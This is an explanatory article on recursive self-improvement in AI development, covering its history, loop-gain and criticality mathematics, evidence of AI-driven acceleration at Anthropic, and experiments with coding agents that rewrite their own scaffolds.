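# Recursive self-improvement in machine learning and the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration

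## What recursive self-improvement and criticality mean

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help produce better AI systems, which then help produce the next ones. Mathematicians discussed the possibility in the 1950s and 1960s, long before any machine could contribute to its own design. Recursive self-improvement is now an ordinary part of work at AI companies, whose models write code, prepare training data and help run experiments for the models that will replace them.

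The open question is how strong this feedback is. If each improvement leads to a smaller one, the effect fades, and progress still depends on new researchers, chips and money from outside. If each improvement leads to a larger one, the gains build on themselves. AI researchers call the threshold between these two cases criticality, a term borrowed from physicists, who make the same distinction for nuclear reactors.

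### What goes into an AI system

A large language model is a program that contains billions of adjustable numbers. Developers train it on text and other data, adjusting the numbers a little at a time so that the program predicts the data better. Later rounds of training reward it for solving problems and following instructions. Building a model requires algorithms, data, computing power and people. "Algorithms" here covers all the know-how, from how to lay out the network to how to mix the data.

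AI companies use computing power, or compute, in three ways. Training compute produces the models they release. Experimental compute tests research ideas, mostly on smaller models, before a full-size run. Inference compute runs finished models for customers or the company's own staff. Researchers decide what to try, but much of their work is more routine. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* describes adjusting settings, running thousands of tests and looking for ways to get more out of the same hardware. Research effort means the combined input of human researchers, AI researchers and experiments.

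A finished model can help with almost any stage of this process. It can write and debug training code, generate or grade its successor's training examples, or speed up the low-level programs that run on the chips. It can propose experiments and analyse the results. It can also improve its own scaffold, the code, prompts, tools and memory around a language model that let it carry out long tasks as an agent. More slowly, sales of one model pay for the chips that train the next. These routes differ in their development cycle, the time between an improvement in AI capability and its effect on the making of the next system. A faster chip program can save time the same week, while a better idea about training may have no effect until the next large model is finished months later.

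Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in the phrase is. The question is fair, because no program here rewrites itself in isolation. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, answers that the "self" is the whole research and development system: models, laboratories, computers, test procedures and the people who work with them.

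### Three definitions in use

Everyone who uses the term "recursive self-improvement" means feedback from what models can do to the improvement of models, but they disagree about how much feedback it takes. Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), researchers at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, compared definitions of the term. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Elon Musk use it for any such feedback, which is also how it is used on the discussion site LessWrong. The researcher Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Favaro and Clark, writing for Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reserve it for improvement that has become fully autonomous.

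A quantity grows exponentially if it grows by the same percentage every year, and faster than exponentially if that percentage keeps rising, for example from 50% in one year to 60% in the next and 75% in the year after. In the extreme case, the first doubling takes a year, the second six months, the third three months, and so on. These times add up to two years, so the quantity passes every finite value by the end of the second year. In the strict mathematical sense, an "intelligence explosion" is growth of this extreme kind, but the phrase is also used loosely for any very fast, self-reinforcing rise in AI capability.

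Whether recursive self-improvement (RSI) has already happened depends on the definition, so writers may disagree about it even when they agree on the facts. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the loosest definition, a technology contributing to its own improvement, could describe almost any technology since the dawn of humanity. News coverage tends to use a strict definition: CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* (2026) describes systems that build better versions of themselves "without human intervention". In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discusses how much AI is already speeding up AI research, but says that a naive extrapolation puts "full RSI" less than a year away.

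Cunningham and colleagues abandoned the term for technical purposes and asked instead when feedback becomes strong enough for *self-sustaining acceleration*, meaning AI progress that speeds up even when outside inputs such as human researchers and compute stay constant. The broad definition of recursive self-improvement fits well with that approach because it assumes that feedback exists and leaves its strength to be measured.

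### From the atomic pile to the intelligence explosion

The threshold idea first appears in Turing's (1950) reply to Ada Lovelace's objection that a machine can do only what people tell it to do. Turing granted that a person might "inject" an idea into a machine and that the machine might respond and then fall quiet, like a piano string after the hammer strikes it. He then compared the machine to an atomic pile, an early nuclear reactor. A neutron that enters a small pile from outside causes a disturbance that dies away, but if the pile is large enough, the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile.

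Turing thought most human minds resemble the small pile. An idea put to one of them produces on average "less than one idea in reply". A smaller number are supercritical, and in these a single idea may set off a whole theory. Turing asked, "Can a machine be made to be super-critical?" but left the question open. He acknowledged that the passage was one of his "recitations tending to produce belief" rather than a proof. It also concerns ideas multiplying inside one mind, not machines building other machines.

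In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing, imagined a machine able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good called it the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He was partly answering B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television that building a machine with human intelligence was pointless because it was easier to produce human brains by having children. Good thought Bowden had overlooked what would follow if a machine went well beyond human intelligence, which he considered fairly probable for one costing twice as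 much.

Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. Even if a machine can design a better one, the improvement may be small and the next step may be harder. Cunningham and colleagues make this objection, arguing that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find or if some other input limits the loop. A less famous prediction of Good's has held up better. He expected that, until an ultraintelligent machine existed, the best intellectual work would come from people and machines in very close partnership, which reasonably describes an AI company in 2026.

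Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who popularised and perhaps coined the phrase "recursive self-improvement", applied Turing's reactor analogy to Good's machine. Yudkowsky (2008) recalled that in 1933, when splitting a handful of nuclei took weeks of labour, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the hope of power from the atom as "moonshine". Nine years later Enrico Fermi's team was stacking graphite and uranium in a squash court at the University of Chicago to start the first self-sustaining nuclear reaction. The reaction depended on *k*, the average number of neutrons from one fission that go on to cause another. Yudkowsky inferred that an AI might likewise make "a huge jump in intelligence after reaching some threshold of criticality". In a later paper he restated the problem in terms of investment, as how fast a mind grows when it reinvests its intelligence in becoming more intelligent.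 It is disputed whether research behaves enough like a pile of uranium for these ideas to apply.

### Loop gain

The counterpart of *k* for AI is the loop gain: the further proportional improvement that one unit of improvement brings about after passing once round the feedback loop. Suppose researchers find a way to make a model 1% better, and the better model helps them to make its successor a further 0.5% better than it would otherwise have been. The loop gain is 0.5. That half-unit goes round in turn and yields a quarter, then an eighth, and the total comes to

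1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 2.

For any constant gain *g* below 1, the series adds up to 1/(1 − *g*), which is 10 for a gain of 0.9. At a gain of 1 each pass adds as much as the one before, and at 1.1 each pass adds more, so in both cases the sum grows without limit. A loop is subcritical if its gain is below 1, critical if it is exactly 1, and supercritical if it is above 1.

| Loop gain | Total after 5 passes | After 10 passes | After 50 passes | Limit |
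|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.97 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 4.69 | 6.86 | 9.95 | 10 |
| 1.0 | 6 | 11 | 51 | none |
| 1.1 | 7.72 | 18.5 | 1,281 | none |

Subcritical feedback can still greatly amplify improvements that come from outside the loop. A steady gain of 0.5 doubles the eventual value of each one, and a gain of 0.9 multiplies it by ten. Progress can be very fast as long as people keep adding researchers and chips, but it doesn't keep speeding up without them.

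Systems just below and just above the threshold also look alike at first. After five passes, gains of 0.9 and 1.1 produce totals of 4.69 and 7.72, a gap that noisy measurements of AI progress could easily hide. After fifty passes, the difference is obvious. Burtsev uses a fuller model, whose "reproduction number" is the strength of the feedback divided by the rate at which further progress becomes harder. He likewise concludes that a system that has only just become supercritical may be hard to distinguish from one that is speeding up for ordinary reasons.

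Each term in the series is one pass through the development cycle, so the speed of improvement also depends on how long a pass takes. At a gain of 1.1, the amount added per pass doubles in about seven passes, which means seven years if a pass takes a year and seven months if it takes a month. The gain can also change. In Burtsev's model, a loop can become supercritical and amplify for a while before its gain drops back below 1 as the easier discoveries run out.

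### Units of measurement

Estimating a loop gain requires a measure of how strongly one thing affects another. Economists use elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in one input, with the other inputs held fixed. If 1% more researchers produce 0.4% more discoveries, the elasticity is 0.4, and doubling the number of researchers yields about 32% more discoveries. Elasticities along a chain multiply. If 1% better algorithms make a model 0.5% more capable, and 1% more capability speeds up research by 0.6%, then 1% better algorithms speed up research by 0.3% along that route. The full condition for self-sustaining acceleration uses the sum of such products over every route.

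Algorithmic efficiency, written *A*, is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. By 2026, better algorithms had made it 700 times faster to train a model that predicts text equally well, so a run that once took a week would take about a quarter of an hour on the same machines. This figure covers only one old and modest level of ability, and the researchers warn that a fuller account would also consider what models can do in practice and how the savings vary with scale. Returns to research, written *r*, are the long-run percentage growth in algorithmic efficiency for each 1% growth in research effort. If effort grows by 10% and efficiency ends up 12% higher, *r* is roughly 1.2.

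Efficiency measures how few resources developers need to reach a given capability. Capability itself has two common measures, both of which Cunningham and colleagues consider flawed. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. This puts models from different years on the same scale, even after the older tests have become too easy. This report uses the ECI mainly to measure rates of progress. If a company's best models gained 10 points in one year and 19 in the next, progress was 1.9 times as fast in the second year.

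METR measures a model's capability by its time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds with a stated probability. It rates the difficulty of each task by how long a human expert needs for it, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains. In late 2025 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. METR has since revised its tasks, but the gap between these figures shows why a five-hour horizon at 50% success does not mean that someone can hand over five hours of work and rely on the result.

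Uplift is the factor by which AI use raises the output of a person or a research organisation. Individual and organisational uplift can differ widely. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that, in informal polls and interviews, Anthropic employees with access to the company's most capable internal model estimated they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Over a similar period, the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

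### Fast progress, automated research and self-sustaining acceleration

That doubling comes from a report that METR published on 5 November 2026, after an 11-week assessment that drew on Anthropic's confidential data. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on its own version of the ECI had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This is evidence of fast progress but only weak evidence of feedback, since a company can also speed up progress by hiring more people and buying more chips. Burtsev calls rapid capability growth neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of criticality.

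METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI but stressed that the figure was uncertain. The estimate is evidence of feedback, but it does not show that research at Anthropic runs without people. CNA reports that METR found AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training.

Full automation is neither necessary nor sufficient for self-sustaining acceleration. If AI did all the research in a laboratory, but discoveries became harder so quickly that the loop gain was 0.7, progress would slow down with a fixed stock of chips. Another laboratory might keep people in charge of every experiment and still have a gain of 1.1 because its staff check and adopt the models' contributions quickly. Its progress would speed up without new staff. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish research that AI could do as well as people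 at equal cost from research that it actually does, since regulation or slow adoption may keep people in the job.

Acceleration is self-sustaining if it would continue even after the number of researchers and the amount of compute stopped growing. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up, but this doesn't show that the speed-up would have happened with compute held fixed. A loop gain of 0.5 would make the pace roughly double once and then stay there, but the first few passes of a supercritical loop might look the same.

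## The condition for a self-sustaining acceleration

A loop gain above 1 means that better AI adds to research effort faster than research becomes harder. Economists had an equation for how research becomes harder, decades before anyone applied it to AI. Treating AI as a source of research effort in that equation gives the threshold.

### The Jones equation

The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995 to describe how research turns into economic growth. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call it the "Jones law of motion" and note that economists have used versions of it to measure the returns to research in several fields. Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI in this form:

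rate of improvement in A = L^λ · A^(1−β)

*A* is algorithmic efficiency and *L* is the amount of research labour. The full equation has a constant factor that only sets the units.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures crowding. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress in a year. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons to expect a λ below 1: extra researchers may duplicate each other's work, and the most valuable projects may be hard to split up. At λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 52%.

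The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β were 0, a team of constant size would improve *A* by the same percentage every year, however good the algorithms already were. This is plausible because a trick that saves a tenth of the compute does so from any starting point. With a positive β, the yearly percentage shrinks because researchers find the easy improvements first and can find each only once. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, mentions two easy improvements that AI researchers have already made: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of training data. At β = 0.5, every doubling of *A* cuts a fixed team's growth rate by 29%.

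Dividing both sides of the equation by *A* turns the absolute gain into a growth rate:

growth rate of A = L^λ / A^β

For any positive β, this rate falls as *A* rises unless *L* rises too, so progress by a fixed number of people slows down. Cunningham and colleagues report that this is the usual pattern in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has required increasing research effort.

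The growth rate of *A* stays constant when the gain from new researchers, λ times the growth rate of *L*, equals the slowdown from harder problems, β times the growth rate of *A*. *A* then grows λ/β times as fast as *L*. This ratio is the returns to research, *r*. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, *r* is 1.2.

### When AI systems replace the researchers

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* has a short derivation of the threshold. Suppose AI systems do all the research and the stock of chips stays fixed. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. *L* is then proportional to *A*, and putting *A* in its place gives, apart from a constant,

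growth rate of A = A^λ / A^β = A^(λ−β).

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as *A* rises, and progress speeds up with no new people or chips. Since *r* = λ/β, the condition is *r* > 1. Under these assumptions *A* also grows without bound within a finite time, so *r* > 1 is also the condition for an intelligence explosion in the strict sense.

To keep its growth rate steady through one doubling of *A*, a field needs 2^(1/*r*) times as many researchers. At *r* = 1.2 it needs 1.78 times as many, and the doubling of *A* supplies twice as many, so progress speeds up. At *r* = 0.7 it needs 2.69 times as many but gets only twice as many, so progress slows down. At *r* = 1 the two are equal, and the growth rate stays constant. Chan and colleagues add that acceleration lasts only as long as *r* stays above 1.

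Eth and Davidson (2025) make the same point in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* with a toy model that needs no exponents. One AI researcher writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that 18, the doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If they take 3 papers and then 4.5, the doublings last 2 months, 1.5 months and a little over 1 month, and progress accelerates. Research gets harder in both cases, but in the second the number of papers needed rises by only half each time while the number of researchers doubles. The doublings then shorten so quickly that any number of them would fit within eight months. The model leaves out crowding, so λ in the Jones equation is 1, and *r* is about 0.63 in the first case and 1.71 in the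 second.

This derivation relies on strong assumptions. Epoch AI warns that it treats thinking as the only input to progress. If researchers also need experiments, and better software doesn't greatly reduce the resources those require, the derivation overstates the case for acceleration. It also assumes a fixed stock of chips, which understates the case because companies keep buying more.

The derivation also uses *A* for two different things. Algorithmic efficiency is usually measured by the compute needed to train a model, while the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the compute needed to run a trained model. Eth and Davidson expect the two to improve at roughly similar rates. If they don't, an *r* estimated from training efficiency is weaker evidence about the threshold.

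### Two worked cases

The figures below are illustrative calculations from the equation, with exponents chosen to fall on either side of the threshold. They are not estimates or results from the cited papers. In both cases, *A* starts out growing at a rate that would triple it in a year, the pace Cunningham and colleagues assume in their calibration. Both cases also assume that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips.

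With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 1.52 because the workforce is larger and by 0.71 because the problems are harder. The product is 1.07, so the growth rate rises by about 7% per doubling. If crowding is worse, with λ = 0.35 and the same β, the larger workforce multiplies the growth rate by only 1.27. The product is then 0.90, so the growth rate falls by about 10% per doubling.

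| Years from start | A with λ = 0.6 (r = 1.2) | A with constant growth (r = 1) | A with λ = 0.35 (r = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 3 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 12.0 | 9 | 6.7 |
| 3 | 54.5 | 27 | 14.6 |
| 4 | 326 | 81 | 29.2 |
| 5 | 2,892 | 243 | 55.0 |

After one year, the accelerating case reaches 3.2 times its starting efficiency instead of 3 times, a difference well within the error of any existing measurement. In the fifth year alone, *A* grows nearly ninefold at *r* = 1.2 and less than twofold at *r* = 0.7.

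At *r* = 1.2 the exact solution is A = (1 − 0.11*t*)^(−10), with *t* in years, and it diverges after about nine years. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the equation must stop describing research before then. Eth and Davidson accept that *r* has to fall to zero as software approaches the physical limits of fixed hardware, but they see no good reason for those limits to lie just above the level of the first systems able to automate AI research.

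The date of divergence is also very sensitive to the exponents. It would be 18 years away with λ = 0.55 and about four and a half years away with λ = 0.7, although *A* after the first year would be 3.1 and 3.5 respectively, both close to 3.2.

The value of *r* determines whether the growth rate rises or falls, but how quickly it does so also depends on β. Tadepalli shows that the growth rate changes by β(*r* − 1) per cent for each 1% rise in *A*. At *r* = 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last in Eth and Davidson's model without crowding, but only 11% longer in the table's case.

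### When AI does only part of the work

AI does not yet do all the research at any laboratory, so research labour is not simply proportional to *A*. Cunningham and colleagues replace *L* with research effort, *R*, which also includes human researchers and experiments. They then follow an improvement round the loop. Better algorithms raise the capability of models, *C*, and more capable models raise research effort. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration becomes

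returns to research × elasticity of R to C × elasticity of C to A > 1.

The left-hand side is the loop gain, and the condition follows from the Jones equation. Let *e* be the product of the two elasticities, so that a 1 per cent rise in *A* raises research effort by *e* per cent. The extra effort raises the growth rate by λ*e* per cent, and the harder problems lower it by β per cent. Growth speeds up if λ*e* is larger than β, which is the same as *r* × *e* > 1. With full automation and a proportional workforce, *e* is 1.

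So *r* > 1 is not enough while AI does only part of the work. If the two elasticities are 0.5 and 0.6, their product *e* is 0.3, and an *r* of 1.2 gives a loop gain of only 0.36. To reach the threshold, research effort would have to respond almost three times as strongly to better algorithms. An *r* below 1 can also be enough, because better algorithms may make AI researchers more capable as well as more numerous. If 1% more efficiency added 1.5% to research effort, an *r* of 0.7 would give a loop gain of 1.05, just above the threshold.

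Splitting *e* into two elasticities lets researchers measure them separately, but each depends on the scale used for capability. If every capability score were squared, the elasticity of capability to algorithms would double and the elasticity of research effort to capability would halve, so their product, and therefore the loop gain, would stay the same. The threshold can therefore be defined even though AI capability has no natural unit, but combining elasticities from different studies can easily cause mistakes because the studies may use different scales.

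Cunningham and colleagues' formula requires only the present elasticities, not a theory of how people and AI systems divide up the work. But the result holds only locally, so a loop gain above 1 today may not last. They give the example of two necessary procedures whose compute requirements add together, where AI improves only one of them. If each accounts for half the compute, even reducing one of them to zero only doubles overall efficiency. Progress may speed up while the improvable half shrinks and then stall. Capability can also stop responding to better algorithms, for instance because of a hard ceiling on what models can do. In that case algorithmic efficiency might accelerate while capability did not.

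Tadepalli models the division of work by treating research as a range of tasks, some of which only people can do. He assumes that a surplus of one kind of work can't fully make up for a shortage of another. He objects to measuring all research labour on a single scale because that implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. By the same logic, enough copies of a weak model could replace a strong one.

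Progress in AI then helps research in two ways. Efficiency gains let the same chips do more work on the tasks that AI can already perform, and capability gains increase the share of tasks that AI can perform. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that only humans can do eventually limit the pace of research, and if only capability improves, the company has to spread a fixed amount of compute over a growing number of tasks. Tadepalli concludes that self-sustaining acceleration needs both to improve fast enough, and that a surplus of one can't make up for a lack of the other.

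This condition is demanding. For example, if λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, as before, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (how easily one kind of work can replace another) is 0.5, each doubling of the technology level must raise AI output per chip by at least 78% and shrink the human-only share of tasks by at least a quarter. If that share shrinks by only a tenth per doubling, faster AI work on the other tasks will not produce lasting acceleration.

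In Tadepalli's model, the share of tasks that only humans can do keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, and an explosion is still possible if it shrinks fast enough. This weakens the common objection that some tasks will always need people. However, the model covers only the compute that runs AI researchers and leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training.

### The reproduction number

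Burtsev reaches the threshold from the mathematics of stability. He asks whether a small extra improvement grows or dies away over successive development cycles. His recursive gain, *a*, is the amount by which a small rise in AI's research ability could raise the productivity of later research. Only a fraction χ (chi) of this potential survives testing, review and training to reach the next system. Working against it is frontier hardening, σ (sigma), the rate at which further improvement becomes less productive as capability advances. The reproduction number is

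χ*a* / σ,

or realised recursive gain divided by frontier hardening, and the threshold is 1.

This is the same balance as in the Jones equation. If the logarithm of *A* measures capability in Burtsev's model, frontier hardening is β and realised recursive gain is λ*e*. The reproduction number is then λ*e*/β, which equals the loop gain, *r* × *e*. Neither paper states this translation, but Burtsev describes Cunningham and colleagues' condition as closely related to his own.

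Burtsev's version makes it clearer that the threshold depends on the organisation as well as the model. Suppose the potential gain is 1 and frontier hardening is 0.6. If half the potential gain reaches the next system, the reproduction number is 0.83. If the company gets better at checking and adopting AI-generated work, so that 80% of the gain gets through, the number rises to 1.33 with the same model.

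Improvements also spread between organisations. Two laboratories, each with an internal reproduction number of 0.7, would be subcritical on their own. If each also gained 0.4 from the other's improvements, for example through publications or shared tools, the combined number would be 1.1 and the pair would be supercritical. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to several research fields and to the money that economic growth provides for research. In its model, growth becomes explosive if the combined feedback outweighs diminishing returns.

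### What a subcritical loop does to growth

The threshold condition assumes constant outside inputs, but AI companies have been adding researchers and chips every year. Feedback below the threshold increases the progress that those additions produce. The size of this increase follows from Cunningham and colleagues' equation for steady growth, although they don't derive it.

In steady growth, *A* grows *r* times as fast as research effort. Research effort grows partly because of outside inputs and partly because better algorithms feed back into it:

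growth of R = outside growth + *e* × growth of A.

Multiplying by *r* and solving for the growth of *A* gives

growth of A = *r* × outside growth / (1 − *r* × *e*).

Without feedback, *A* would grow at *r* × outside growth. The loop therefore multiplies long-run growth by 1/(1 − loop gain), which is also the sum of a series of improvements in which each leads to a smaller one. A gain of 0.5 eventually doubles the growth rate, so if *A* had been tripling every year, it would end up growing ninefold every year. A gain of 0.36 would raise the growth rate by 56%.

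Feedback takes time to build up. With β = 0.5 and a starting pace of one tripling a year, a loop with a gain of 0.5 makes growth 27% faster after one year, 50% faster after two and 80% faster after four, approaching but never reaching 100%.

If the company then stops adding people and chips, the growth rate starts to fall again. With the feedback, each further doubling of *A* lowers the growth rate by 16%, compared with 29% for the same β without feedback.

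### Why speed alone does not reveal the regime

A subcritical loop with growing outside inputs can look much like a supercritical loop with fixed ones. The next table compares two hypothetical laboratories that start at the same pace, both with β = 0.5. Laboratory X has a loop gain of 0.5 and keeps adding researchers and chips at a steady rate. Laboratory Y has a loop gain of 1.2 and adds no researchers or chips.

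| Years from start | X: growth rate relative to start | Y: growth rate relative to start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.27 | 1.12 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.28 |
| 4 | 1.80 | 1.78 |
| 6 | 1.93 | 2.93 |
| 8 | 1.98 | 8.26 |

For four years X, the subcritical laboratory, speeds up more than Y, so anyone judging by pace alone would mistake X for the self-sustaining one. If its gain were 0.9, which is still subcritical, X would be growing at five times its starting rate by the fourth year. The curves take clearly different shapes only later, when X levels off and Y speeds up more and more.

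In simple models, adding resources speeds up research without raising the loop gain. If Y doubled its stock of chips once, and with it the number of AI researchers, its growth rate would rise by 52%. Its loop gain would still be 1.2, because the extra chips change neither crowding nor the difficulty of finding ideas. Similarly, in Burtsev's basic model, a higher baseline rate of research strengthens the feedback and the drag in equal proportion, so the reproduction number stays the same. More resources can make an explosion happen sooner if the loop is already supercritical, but in these models they can't make a subcritical loop supercritical. In practice, extra compute might also raise the loop gain, for instance by letting a laboratory test more of the ideas that its models propose.

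Weak feedback can have a large effect over long periods. Burtsev simulates how long AI takes to reach two levels of capability, broad competence and something far beyond it. Without feedback, AI takes 24 years in the simulation to reach the lower level and 96 to reach the higher. In his subcritical scenario, the times fall to about 21 and 74 years, even though by his formula the reproduction number never rises above about 0.18. He chose the inputs to show how the model behaves, not to forecast dates.

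Telling the regimes apart requires knowing what the growth rate would have been with constant outside inputs. Companies are unlikely to freeze hiring and chip purchases for several years to measure this, so the alternative is to estimate the parts of the loop separately. Burtsev recommends measuring recursive gain and frontier hardening over successive development cycles. Cunningham and colleagues want data on the three factors of the loop gain, and they consider the response of research effort to AI capability the hardest to measure.

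## Agents that rewrite their own code

An agent's scaffold is ordinary software, so an agent that can program can edit its own. It reads its code, often together with records of tasks it failed, and changes a copy of itself. The copy then attempts a set of test tasks. If it does well enough, it becomes the starting point for the next change, and in a fully recursive design it also writes that change. This is the shortest feedback loop in AI development. One round takes between half an hour and a few hours in the systems described here, while developing a new model takes months.

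The underlying model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, stay fixed while the agent rewrites its code. A better scaffold can get more out of the model, but it can't add abilities that only training provides. The designers also fix the test tasks and the budget, and usually the rule for choosing which version to develop further. Models that train on their own output and agents that speed up training software belong to other self-improvement loops.

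In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber described the ideal version of such a system, the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites any part of itself once it can prove that the rewrite is beneficial. Nobody can produce such proofs for most changes to real software, so today's systems test changes by experiment instead.

### What counts as recursive gain

An agent can score higher on a benchmark without becoming better at improving agents. For example, a more convenient file viewer may help it repair software but not decide what to change next in its own code. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) proposes a test to distinguish better task performance from a better ability to improve agents. A round shows "positive recursive gain" if a system helps build a successor that can make a further improvement of similar size with less work than its producer needed, or a larger improvement with the same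 resources. Recursive self-improvement requires such gains to continue along a chain of successors.

Sunehag measures each improvement relative to the system that produced it, because a system that starts closer to a fixed score can reach it more easily without being better at making improvements. Suppose an agent uses 10 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) to produce a successor that fails a tenth fewer tasks. The successor passes if it can cut its own failures by a further tenth using 8 million tokens. If it needs 12 million, it fails, even if it is the more skilled improver and needs more tokens only because the remaining faults are harder to fix. The result therefore depends on both skill and difficulty, as the loop gain does. At a constant rate of token use, a loop that kept passing would speed up.

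Sunehag shows that a simple search procedure can pass several rounds in a row by building an index that reduces the work needed for later searches. None of the experiments with language-model agents described below has demonstrated such a sequence.

### The first systems

In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) started with a short program called an improver. It takes another program and a way of scoring it, prompts a language model for several improved versions, and returns the one with the highest score. The researchers then gave the improver its own code to improve. They scored each new improver by the quality of the solutions it produced on a test problem, and used the best one to run the next round. Each score required running a candidate improver on the problem several times, which multiplied the computation needed.

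The task was to recover a hidden rule from labeled ten-bit strings, some with wrong labels. GPT-4 rewrote the improver to use established search methods such as genetic algorithms, and average performance over five runs rose during the first three rounds. Performance fell when the fixed model inside the same loop was GPT-3.5 or Mixtral, both weaker than GPT-4.

An improver from the fourth round also beat the original on five new problems. It scored 75.1% on a logic puzzle, compared with 21.2% for the original, but only 22.1% compared with 20.6% on a problem of assigning facilities to locations. These results are evidence that it is a better general-purpose optimiser, although Zelikman and colleagues warn that an improver that does better on such tasks need not be better at improving itself.

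*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied the loop to a complete coding agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The system keeps an archive of every version that can still edit code. In each round it picks a parent from the archive, favouring versions with high scores and few descendants. The parent reads logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and programs it. The new version attempts 10 tasks as a first check and, if it passes, 50 more. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from open-source software projects, the best versions then attempt another 140.

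After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the score on SWE-bench had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. A separate run on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. Many of the changes were practical, such as viewing part of a file instead of all of it, or making several attempts at a task and choosing the best.

Two controls help explain the gains. In one, the original agent, rather than its improved descendants, wrote every change. Scores rose in the early rounds, then levelled off below those of the full system, which suggests that the full system's later agents had become better at modifying code like their own. In the other control, the researchers removed the archive and always built on the latest working version, so one bad change held back everything after it. The full system recovered from such setbacks, and the ancestors of its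 best agent include two versions that scored worse than their parents.

The improved scaffold also worked with other models. On SWE-bench, it raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 19.0% to 59.5% and that of OpenAI's o3-mini from 23.0% to 33.0%. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score.

### Gains per round and transfer in 2026

Later systems changed how the loop chooses among versions. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) places in the same line of work, rates an agent by how well its descendants perform. This is closer to Sunehag's test, since an agent with a mediocre score may still produce successful descendants.

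*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) removes task scores from the loop. Its system, ELITE, writes seven separate changes to the same parent, compares the resulting code and combines the compatible ideas in one successor. Automatic checks confirm only that the successor runs and can still use its tools. The researchers compared ELITE with the two earlier systems, starting all three from the same scaffold and using DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the model. The table gives averages over three runs.

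| | Start | Darwin Gödel Machine | Huxley-Gödel Machine | ELITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (60 tasks) | 60.0% | 86.7% | 88.3% | 85.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 64.0% | 63.3% | 65.3% | 73.3% |
| Polyglot | 64.0% | 62.7% | 64.7% | 69.3% |
| Hours per run | – | 43.2 | 15.7 | 4.9 |
| Estimated cost per run | – | $45 | $30 | $8 |

The two older systems selected their agents using the same 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks used for the final score, and almost none of their gain carried over to the other benchmarks. A variant of ELITE that kept the highest-scoring of its seven changes had the same problem, scoring 91.7% on SWE-bench Pro in a single run but only 62.0% on Polyglot, below the unmodified agent's score. With a second model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, the older systems' gains transferred somewhat better, but still less well than ELITE's.

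The Darwin Gödel Machine's gains had transferred well in 2025. Its first agent was much weaker, so it may have lacked basic tools that help on any programming task. A better starting agent leaves fewer such improvements to find.

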